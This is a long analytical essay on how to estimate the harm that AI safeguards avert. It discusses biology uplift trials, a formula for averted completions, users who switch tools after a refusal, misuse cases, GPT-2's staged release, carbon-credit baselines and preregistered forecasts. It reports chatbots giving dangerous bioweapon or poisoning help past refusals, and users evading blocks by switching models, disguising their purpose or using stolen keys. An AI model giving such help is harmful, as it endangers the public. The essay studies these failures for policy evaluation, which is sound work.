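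People who planned well may also have been better at lab work, so the others might not have reached 41% even with a correct plan. Still, a large share of the failures happened before the lab work began. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

### Trials on computers and on paper

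People with AI do much better when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for novices with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

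The gain from AI depended on what other sources people had. On one long virology problem, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and the AI group scored slightly lower (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had already supplied much of what the AI would have found, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If they are right, a safeguard averts less harm when the attacker already has good sources.

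Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards on, so they measured the help that gets through. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, and the researchers conclude that current protections hardly reduce misuse. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a student might ask, rather than pursuing a weapon through months of increasingly suspicious requests. Also, only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its stronger protections. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a safeguard that blocks the most alarming questions also blocks most of the useful help.

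A smaller laboratory trial points in the same direction as the pooled Active Site estimate, but it is weak evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

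Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials should concentrate on how people use the AI and where it fails to help them, since the trials usually can't achieve statistical significance. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

In 2026, for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. Graders marked the protocols against a list of requirements. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview without its safeguards and averaged 64% of the available marks. Six had only the internet and averaged 37%. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The graders also looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 of these, and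 the best protocol had two.

Marks and working protocols can give very different pictures of uplift. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), put the internet group's average at about ten critical failures and estimated that a person who averages four should produce a protocol with none about 2% of the time. That is the answer if the errors fall at random:

e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

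e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005%

On this assumption, Mythos Preview raised the marks by a factor of 1.7 but the chance of a flawless protocol by a factor of about 400. The true chance of a flawless protocol is probably below 2%, because all but two participants had at least four critical failures, which suggests that nearly everyone made some of the same errors. Someone would also still have to carry out the protocol, which Anthropic notes would be hard even for experts.

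The Active Site trial does not show how far novices would get in a laboratory with Anthropic's later, stronger models. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and in its September system card it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), encourages Anthropic to enlarge its human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

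### From uplift to averted completions

A short formula turns an uplift estimate into an estimate of what a safeguard averts. Suppose N people attempt the core sequence and a share p of them would succeed without AI. An unguarded model multiplies that share by the uplift, u, so N × p × u people succeed. Now add a safeguard that denies all useful help to a share b of them. Those people succeed at the unaided rate and everyone else at the uplifted rate:

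completions with the safeguard = N × p × (b + (1 − b) × u)

Subtracting this from N × p × u leaves N × p × b × (u − 1), or in words:

averted completions = attempts × unaided success × share blocked × (uplift − 1)

Take 1,000 hypothetical attempts, the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a safeguard that blocks 90% of people, and the pooled uplift of 1.32:

1,000 × 0.066 × 0.9 × 0.32 ≈ 19

At the upper end of the interval, with an uplift of 2.35, the safeguard averts about 80 completions. At the lower end, with an uplift of 0.69, it averts about −18. A negative number means the AI's advice hindered novices overall, so blocking it would have let more of them finish. That could happen if people wasted weeks on wrong answers. Using the plain count of finishers instead of the pooled estimate gives −12, with a range from −45 to 96.

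These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about uplift. The unaided rate comes from five successes among 76 people, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from about 3% to 14%. With uplift held at 1.32, varying the unaided rate over that interval means the central answer of 19 could be from about 8 to 40.

The 90% is invented and easy to misuse. It has to be the share of people denied help over a whole project, not the share of requests blocked. A classifier that blocks nine questions out of ten may stop nobody if the tenth answer is enough, and a person who gets the same help from another company's model or an open-weight one hasn't been denied it. If the safeguard denies help to only 10% of people, the figure falls from 19 to 2.

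The unaided success rate multiplied by (uplift − 1) is the rise in the success rate, here about 2 percentage points. The AI safety researcher Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, gives a rise of 15 points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If a safeguard on a model with that effect blocked 90% of the same 1,000 attempts, it would avert 135 completions.

### Why a completion is not an attack

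The formula counts people who finish three laboratory tasks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues also simplified the cloning task and let people work on the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. The virus can't replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza.

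If one completion in a thousand led to a working weapon and a mass-casualty attack, the safeguard in the example would have averted an expected 0.019 attacks. The expected number would reach one only after more than 50,000 attempts. Both the one-in-a-thousand rate and the number of attempts are guesses that no uplift trial can improve.

The number a safeguard might avert per thousand real attempts could be higher than 19. AI might help more with omitted steps, such as finding suppliers or planning, than it does with cell culture, and a determined person may have years and a group of friends instead of 156 hours alone.

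### Small numbers, novices and missing experts

Hong and colleagues planned the trial for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Far fewer people finished than they or outside forecasters had expected. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no effect. The trial gives stronger evidence against a large effect, because the upper end of the pooled interval is 2.35.

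A bigger trial would help, but it would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.32-fold uplift from a starting rate of 6.6%. Giving people more time, so that more of them finish, would probably be cheaper. Counting intermediate steps also helps, as the Active Site results show, though researchers then have to debate how much each step matters.

Another complaint is that the trial tested the wrong people. Trained biologists are far more likely than novices to succeed, so a small proportional increase in their success rate can matter more than a large one for novices. Suppose that AI raises trained biologists' success rate from 40% to 44%. The same formula gives 36 averted completions per 1,000 attempts, almost twice the figure for novices. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and nobody knows how many of either would try.

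Expert trials are hard to run. In the discussion under *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a 2026 forum post, one participant doubted that researchers could establish a reliable baseline for experts. Another replied that with about a hundred experts, random assignment would even out the differences in ability. That is right in principle, but Anthropic's control group had six people, who only wrote a protocol. Ordinary research provides some evidence about trained scientists at the bench. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall reported that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT had found that scientists used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. However, those scientists chose when to use AI rather than being randomly assigned to it, and their aims differ from an attacker's.

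### Unskilled users and late results

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than a skilled user would. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or made them worse. But people in the Active Site trial who used AI more did not do noticeably better at cell culture.

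How serious this is depends on the attacker. An average novice attacker may be no better at using a chatbot than the average volunteer, in which case the trial measured the right thing. But a claim about catastrophe concerns the most capable few among thousands of possible attackers, and they may be much better at using AI than the average participant. Researchers could test whether skill with AI changes the result by training one group of participants for weeks instead of four hours.

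The results also arrive late. In a February 2026 essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Righetti wrote that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published, about six months after the last session, companies had moved on to even newer models. Righetti proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether quicker computer-based tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. Companies would still run the quick tests for every release, and they could tighten the safeguards if a trial later found more danger than expected. Righetti accepts that this wouldn't work for models that a company can't recall, or for dangers too great to tolerate for a few months.

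Staff time was a bigger obstacle than money for the Active Site trial, which took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a set of computer-based biology questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the main AI companies, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

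A late trial is less of a problem for checking a claim of averted harm than for deciding whether to release a model. A trial of Opus 4 in 2027 would still be relevant to a claim about what its safeguards prevented in 2025. But the company would have to keep the old model running and let researchers use it without safeguards. The researchers would also need participants who were no more used to AI than people were in 2025, and such participants get harder to find every year.

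Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop. Companies that do so will sometimes safeguard a model that turns out to give little uplift, so a safeguard's presence is not evidence that the model was dangerous without it.

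## Comparisons with cases where the safeguard was missing

Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps a volunteer with a set task, but not how many people would try to cause a disaster. To learn about that, investigators have to study real events. They look for a time, a place or a model in which the safeguard was absent or failed, and use the harm there as the baseline:

averted harm ≈ harm in the comparison case − harm with the safeguard

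Safeguards are not randomly assigned, so investigators have to argue that a case with the safeguard and a case without it would otherwise have turned out alike. The assumptions they need depend on the comparison.

| Comparison | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | A company lifts a restriction on a model | Nothing else that affects the harm changed at the same time |
| Between places | One country requires a safeguard and its neighbour does not | Harm would otherwise have followed the same trend in both |
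| Between models | One model refuses dangerous requests and another does not | Similar people use both, and blocked users do not switch |

### Blocked users who go elsewhere

The assumption about switching often fails. Suppose two models each have ten users who are planning a crime. The first model's developer adds a safeguard, which stops none of its ten planners but leads five of them to move to the second model. An investigator who then finds five planners on the guarded model and fifteen on the other might conclude that the safeguard stopped ten. Switching to another model, tool or method in this way is called displacement.

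In September 2026, authorities in Pakistan arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly put methanol in his father's food, without effect. According to Geo News' *Chatbot that called FBI* (2026), he then asked Claude why nothing had happened. When Claude refused to guide him further, he replied that he had Grok, and he reportedly consulted Grok and ChatGPT. Anthropic had meanwhile alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Pakistan. The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance* adds that investigators found several chemicals at his home. The boy denies planning anything, and a court granted him bail after his father forgave him.

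If the allegations are true, he kept searching after the refusal, and the report to the FBI deserves most of any credit for preventing a second attempt. But the accounts don't include the other chatbots' answers, so even in this case nobody can say how much help he got by switching.

A simple correction is to multiply a safeguard's apparent effect by 1 − d × r, where d is the share of blocked people who go elsewhere and r is the share of the lost help they recover there. With invented figures, if 70% switch and recover 80% of the help, the corrected effect is 44% of the apparent one (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). The value of r depends on what alternatives are available. Geo News cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots regularly assisted with planning violent attacks. Switching can still delay an attacker and give a second company a chance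 to notice them.

### The ChatGPT lapse of 2025

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, beginning in the summer of 2025, and that some had received usable answers. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, including step-by-step guides that they said a high-school biology student could follow.

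*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that most of the queries were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the Journal that it refers such queries to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) points out that US law did not require a report.

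In this case, the model's refusals failed for some users, but a second safeguard, account bans, still worked. No published report links any of these users to an attack. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an AI-generated entry that identifies no victim, nevertheless classifies the lapse as an incident that caused harm rather than a hazard.

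The absence of a known mass attack is better evidence than the absence of known poisonings, which are easy to miss. In November 2026 a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that he fell severely ill in July 2025 and recovered. Prosecutors dropped the charges against his wife in April 2026 for lack of evidence, partly because investigators had no preserved physical evidence or medical documentation. Nothing published connects this case to the exchanges in the Journal's report, but the case suggests that a poisoner could use a chatbot without anyone establishing that a crime took place.

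How much the lack of a mass attack shows depends on how many of the hundreds were determined to carry one out. Call that number K, and let q be the chance that such a person, once armed with the answers, would succeed. Bans may stop a share s of them first. If their chances are independent, the probability of seeing no attack is:

(1 − q × (1 − s))ᴷ

The table gives some results for illustrative values.

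| Determined users (K) | Chance each succeeds (q) | No attack, if bans stop nobody | No attack, if bans stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% | 97% |
| 30 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% | 74% |

Only in one cell would the absence of an attack be surprising. If the bans were useless and three determined users each had a 60% chance of success, there would be a 6% chance of no attack. The absence of an attack is therefore evidence against there having been several capable, determined attackers whom nothing else could stop, but it is evidence against very little else. Some users may also not have finished, since a weapon can take longer than a year to make and banned users can keep answers they have already copied.

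Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate K from the published reports, and even a company that has read the conversations may be unable to. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) counts five biology cases involving state-linked scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, but that Anthropic withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

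Police investigations don't always establish whether an attack would have happened. In November 2026 police in Lahore, Pakistan, arrested a 17-year-old student over a conversation with Claude about bombing a college. They found no chemicals, weapons or explosives in his home, as IANS's *17-year-old arrested in Lahore after Claude AI chat reveals blast plans* (2026) reports. Geo News describes another 17-year-old, in Karachi, who had discussed a murder plan with Claude and told investigators that he was writing a story. They could not prosecute him but kept him under watch.

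Comparing these cases with a Canadian one can exaggerate the effect of reporting users to the police, because flagged users usually reach the news only through an arrest or an attack. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had flagged a user's conversations months before a school shooting but did not alert the police, and according to Geo News that user later killed eight people. No attack followed in the cases where a company reported the user. But the comparison leaves out users who were flagged but never reported and who then did nothing. Counting them would lower the rate of violence among unreported users, perhaps to almost nothing.

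### What happens when unguarded models catch up

Open-weight models offer a broader test because users can remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. If safeguards on closed models are preventing a catastrophe, harm should rise once equally capable open-weight models spread.

How soon that should happen depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight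 models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months. FutureSearch reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, eight months behind. None of these estimates is specific to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, so a lag of four to ten months means that open-weight models of similar general ability appeared between September 2025 and March 2026. By early December 2026, they had been available for roughly nine to fifteen months, and nobody had publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to one. This is some evidence against the claim that Opus 4's safeguards alone were preventing frequent disasters. The Active Site trial also gives reason to expect no such attacks, since novices with models of that generation did little better than novices without them.

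A record this short is poor evidence about rare disasters and almost none about the stronger models that came later. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models of equal ability should arrive between October 2026 and February 2027, so the test of the safeguards on Anthropic's models has barely begun.

Other changes could hide a real effect. Defenders also get better AI, and Project Glasswing gave some of them a strong model before the public had anything like it. If they used the lead to repair their software, hacking might not rise when open-weight models catch up, even though the restriction had prevented a great deal of it by giving defenders time to make those repairs. A rise in harm would be ambiguous too, since there may be more attackers, or they may have learned to use their existing tools better.

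Displacement also makes the catch-up test harder to interpret. Once a good open-weight model exists, blocking someone from a closed model may prevent little, because that person can download the open one. The closed model's safeguards then mostly avert the harm that would have happened before open-weight models caught up. For example, if unguarded access to a new model would add one percentage point a year to the chance of catastrophe, safeguards would avert about a third of a point over a four-month lead. They would avert more if attackers were slow to switch.

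There is some sign that people who misuse AI models are slow to switch to free ones. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who used a stolen key (a credential that gives software access to a model) for about three weeks to attack further targets through Claude. The scientists in the biology cases also evaded Anthropic's regional controls. People would have less reason to go to this trouble if a free model served them equally well. But Anthropic can see only those who chose Claude, and it selected its cases for being notable, so we can't tell from the report how many others had already switched.

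Hacking and fraud would make a better test than biological weapons because they happen often enough to measure. An investigator could choose a skill, find the date when an open-weight model first matched a closed model at it, and check whether crimes that use the skill then rose faster than crimes that don't. Anthropic's report does not include this data. It describes attackers of every kind using AI for whole operations, but they used Claude models that had safeguards, so their success can't be attributed to open-weight models.

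### GPT-2, where the company lifted the restriction

OpenAI carried out an early version of this experiment in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

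GPT-2 offers an unusually clean comparison because the model stayed the same when the restriction was lifted, and from November anyone could misuse it. OpenAI and its partners had also looked for harm. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than that of the version released in August. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though monitoring had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

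That statement came on the day of the full release, so it covered only the smaller versions. The following years are more informative, because no flood of fake news from GPT-2 came to light after the full release. That makes it hard to argue that the nine-month restriction had prevented one. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI did, also without any visible disaster.

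Small-scale misuse could have gone unnoticed, since spam isn't labelled with the program that wrote it. OpenAI also used the delay to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. This preparation probably made little difference, because there was no known wave of GPT-2 propaganda to detect, though supporters of staged release could argue that it helped. The most likely reason for the absence is that GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to propagandists. Covert influence campaigns did use later models. In May 2024 OpenAI described five such campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its services.

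Critics of AI safety warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. That is a fair judgment of the 2019 restriction, but it has little bearing on models that can find software flaws or correct a laboratory protocol.

### Forest carbon credits

Each of these comparisons depends on a choice of baseline, which can matter more than any measurement. AI companies have reasons to set it high in some situations and low in others. A company that credits its safeguards needs the blocked answers to have been dangerous, but when reporters obtain dangerous answers that got through, it would prefer those to have been harmless. Futurism quotes Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy on the "enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act on it. That may well be correct, but it also applies to the answers that Anthropic's classifiers block.

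The market for forest carbon credits shows what can happen when the party claiming to have averted a harm also forecasts the harm. A developer raises money to protect a tropical forest and receives a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project keeps out of the air. Airlines and other companies buy these credits to offset their emissions. Verra, an American nonprofit, runs the largest programme.

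Under the rules in force when most of the disputed projects began, a developer worked out its credits roughly as follows:

1. Choose a reference region that resembles the project's forest.
2. Measure how fast people cleared that region over the previous decade or so.
3. Project the clearing forward to forecast what the project's forest would lose over the next ten years.
4. Subtract the clearing that actually happened.
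5. Convert the difference into tonnes of carbon dioxide, with deductions for risks such as "leakage", where loggers simply move to a forest next door.

This is the same subtraction as H0 − H1, and leakage is another name for displacement. A higher forecast produced more credits. An outside auditor checked each project, but the developer chose and paid the auditor, and Verra earned a fee on every credit it issued.

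In August 2023, Thales West and colleagues published an independent check in *Science*, titled "Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation". They examined 26 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of unprotected forest areas in the same country. They chose the weights so that the blend matched the project's forest before the project began, both in past clearing and in features such as terrain and access. They then used clearing in the blend after the start date as the baseline.

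Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The researchers had enough information to calculate credits for 18 of them. Developers had expected these 18 projects to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison areas supported about 5.4 million, or 6%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

A forecast could be far too high without anyone lying. In a 2020 study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and other colleagues pointed out that Brazil's government had cut deforestation sharply after 2004. Developers who projected the earlier rates forward were therefore claiming credit for forest that national policy had saved. But developers could also choose among several approved methods and reference regions, and they had a strong incentive to choose the ones that predicted more clearing.

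### The objections and the later evidence

When an early version of the study appeared in the press in January 2023, Verra rejected the findings, arguing that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation. Developers similarly argued that they put projects where loggers or farmers are about to arrive, so a forest with the same history may face much less danger. This can be true of a single project. The researchers had partly allowed for it by also matching on clearing in the land around each project, but satellite images don't show a logging company's plans. However, a developer could defend almost any forecast this way, by saying that the comparison areas did not face the same threat. A developer who recorded evidence of the threat beforehand, such as a logging permit, would have a much stronger case.

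Edward Mitchard and colleagues made more technical criticisms in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, posted in December 2023. Several of them worked for a company that maps forests for carbon projects. They argued that West's team used a global map of forest loss that is unreliable in some regions, matched projects with poor comparison areas and made calculation errors, and that all of these biased the study against the projects.

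The complaint about the map matters because a map that misses clearing everywhere also understates the difference between protected and unprotected forest. But to explain the whole gap, the map would have to miss about 94% of the forest saved. Poor matching is harder to dismiss, and the best way to check for it is to see what other researchers find with other methods.

In a 2022 study, Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots elsewhere and found 47% less deforestation inside the projects over the first five years. This result and West's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a developer forecasts that people would clear 1,000 hectares without the project. Similar unprotected forest loses 100 hectares, and the project's forest loses 53. The project has cut deforestation by 47%, but it has saved only 47 of the 947 hectares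 it claims, or about 5%. An AI safeguard can likewise be quite effective against a danger that its owner has greatly overstated.

Later studies also found heavy over-crediting, though somewhat less than West's team did. Benedict Probst and colleagues, including West, reviewed studies of several kinds of carbon project in 2024 and estimated that about 25% of the credits for avoided deforestation represented real reductions. Some projects do well. Also in 2024, Maarten Malan and colleagues found that one in Sierra Leone had slowed deforestation by 30% relative to comparison communities.

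Verra changed its rules in November 2023 so that developers no longer forecast their own baselines. Verra now commissions data on deforestation across a whole country or province and divides the expected clearing among projects using a risk map. Each baseline lasts about six years instead of ten. Developers can no longer choose a convenient reference region, although Verra still earns money from the credits.

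### Rules for an AI baseline

An AI developer that claims to have averted harm is in the same position as a forest developer under the old rules. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, a few months after flagging the model as high-risk. Better evidence may have justified the change, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did or whether the lower rating was just convenient, because the company makes both the model and the estimate.

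The baseline should therefore come from someone who gains nothing from a high or a low figure. Letting the developer pick and pay a consultant would repeat the arrangement that failed to catch the inflated forest forecasts. A public body such as AISI is a better candidate because it already tests open and closed models on the same tasks, though governments have interests too, especially if they have promoted a safeguard or a national AI company.

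That body should settle the method before the results come in, so that nobody can change it because it gave an unwelcome answer. The method should specify which harm to count, which models or countries to compare, and how to handle displacement. The baseline figure should follow the comparison cases rather than be fixed in advance, so that it can fall when the danger does. The Brazilian forecasts went wrong because developers fixed a figure and conditions then changed.

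Suppose a company adds a safeguard to a model that is involved in 500 cases of fraud a month. The company forecasts that cases would otherwise have doubled to 1,000, observes 400, and claims to have averted 600. Similar models whose safeguards did not change also started with 500 cases, and now have 450 because the police broke up a gang. With 450 as the baseline, the safeguard averted 50 cases. But if 20 of those 450 cases came from fraudsters who had switched from the company's model, the baseline should be 430. The safeguard then prevented 30 cases on the company's model, but 20 of them happened on other models instead, so the total fell by only 10.

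All these numbers are invented. Getting real ones would require companies to count incidents the same way and let someone check the records. For mass-casualty attacks, nearly all the comparison cases will have zero attacks, so the baseline has to come from attempts and other precursors.

Whoever sets the baseline should publish rival estimates beside it, with the main assumption behind each. For forest credits, independent researchers' estimates of the share of claimed reductions that were real ranged from 6% to 25%, while the developers' own forecasts implied 100%. Credit buyers needed to see that range, and an official deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs a similar one, particularly if the low estimate is close to zero.

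## Predictions recorded in advance

Preregistration means recording a prediction, and how it will be judged, before anyone knows the outcome. It stops both developers and critics from choosing the baseline risk, meaning the risk without safeguards, after the fact. Otherwise, after a year without a catastrophe, a developer can put that risk at 5%, which makes its safeguards look valuable, while a critic can put it at zero. Neither has to defend an estimate published before the outcome was known.

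The record should be public or held by a third party. Otherwise a forecaster could make twenty private predictions and later publish the three that came true.

### What a usable entry contains

An entry about a safeguard needs:

- the harm, with a threshold clear enough for strangers to agree on whether it happened
- the period
- the probability of the harm with the named safeguard and without it
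- the intermediate signs to expect if the danger is real, and if it isn't
- who judges
- what would count against the forecaster

It works best if both sides of a dispute sign the same entry. Here is one for an imaginary developer and an imaginary critic. They first agree on terms:

| Item | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | An epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people and began when someone deliberately released a pathogen they had made with an AI model's help |
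| Period | Releases from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |
| Safeguard | The classifiers that block weapons-related biology questions on the developer's strongest public model |
| Meaning of "without" | The same model and users with the classifiers off, and all other companies' safeguards unchanged |
| Judges | Each side picks one biosecurity specialist and those two pick a third. All three can read the developer's records |
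| What counts against each side | If neither of the first two signs below appears, the developer stops saying that the classifiers prevent attacks. If both appear, the critic stops calling the danger imaginary |

Then each side fills in its own probabilities, which are invented here:

| Prediction | Developer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs, with the classifiers on | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The harm occurs, with the classifiers off | 2% | 0.5% |
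| Sign 1: in a 2027 trial with 300 novices per group, the unguarded model at least doubles success at the core laboratory tasks | 80% | 15% |
| Sign 2: by the end of 2028, the judges find a banned user with laboratory training and a serious plan for mass harm | 60% | 10% |
| Sign 3: in 2027, outside testers get complete weapon instructions past the classifiers within 100 hours | 10% | 50% |

Each result shifts the odds towards the side that thought it more likely. If the trial finds a doubling, the odds shift towards the developer by a factor of 80 ÷ 15, or about 5. If it doesn't, they shift towards the critic by a factor of 85 ÷ 20, or about 4. If the first two signs are independent, seeing both shifts the odds towards the developer by a factor of 32, and seeing neither shifts them towards the critic by a factor of about 10.

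Three years without an epidemic would not favor either side's view, because both sides put the chance of an epidemic with classifiers at 0.5%. They disagree only about the chance without classifiers.

### The 2025 biosecurity forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected paired forecasts of this kind. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. They also asked how that likelihood would change under thirteen AI capabilities and several sets of precautions.

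The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if three measures were also in place: proprietary frontier models, protection against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening at DNA-synthesis companies in major economies.

The 0.4% estimate applies only if developers stop publishing strong open-weight models, which they haven't yet done. If 2028 passes without a catastrophe, that will be little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

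One of the study's predictions quickly proved wrong. The median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers now implied a risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But when the institute surveyed another panel after o3's result, the median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader set of disasters. Because the panels differed, the experts may not have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first panel had overrated the test, or the second had not taken o3's result into account. Nobody would have noticed the mismatch if the condition had not been recorded.

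### The forecast that never resolves

Forecasters usually earn a Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. In the sample entry, a quiet three years would give both sides the same score for the first prediction:

(0.005 − 0)² = 0.000025

While the classifiers stay on, no one can score the developer's forecast of 2% for the world without them, or the critic's 0.5%, so a forecaster could write down any number without penalty. H0, the harm without the safeguard, depends on these forecasts.

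One response is to practise forecasting in simulations, which can be re-run. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FOCUS on questions of the form "how would history have been different?" Because nobody can replay real history, it had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, do this for AI forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play the altered game forward. They can then score forecasts about the altered game against what happened in it.

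This kind of test can identify people or programs that reason well about interventions, but it can't provide the probability of a biological attack. Lee and colleagues caution that their game has fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, so skill at it may not carry over to a world with human-like adversaries who adapt. An attacker looking for a way around a classifier is an adversary of this kind.

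AI forecasters might make recorded predictions easier to produce. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

### Testing forecasters on one link

If evaluators can't score a whole forecast, they can score its measurable steps, such as how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. People who predict those steps well may deserve more trust about the rest of the forecast.

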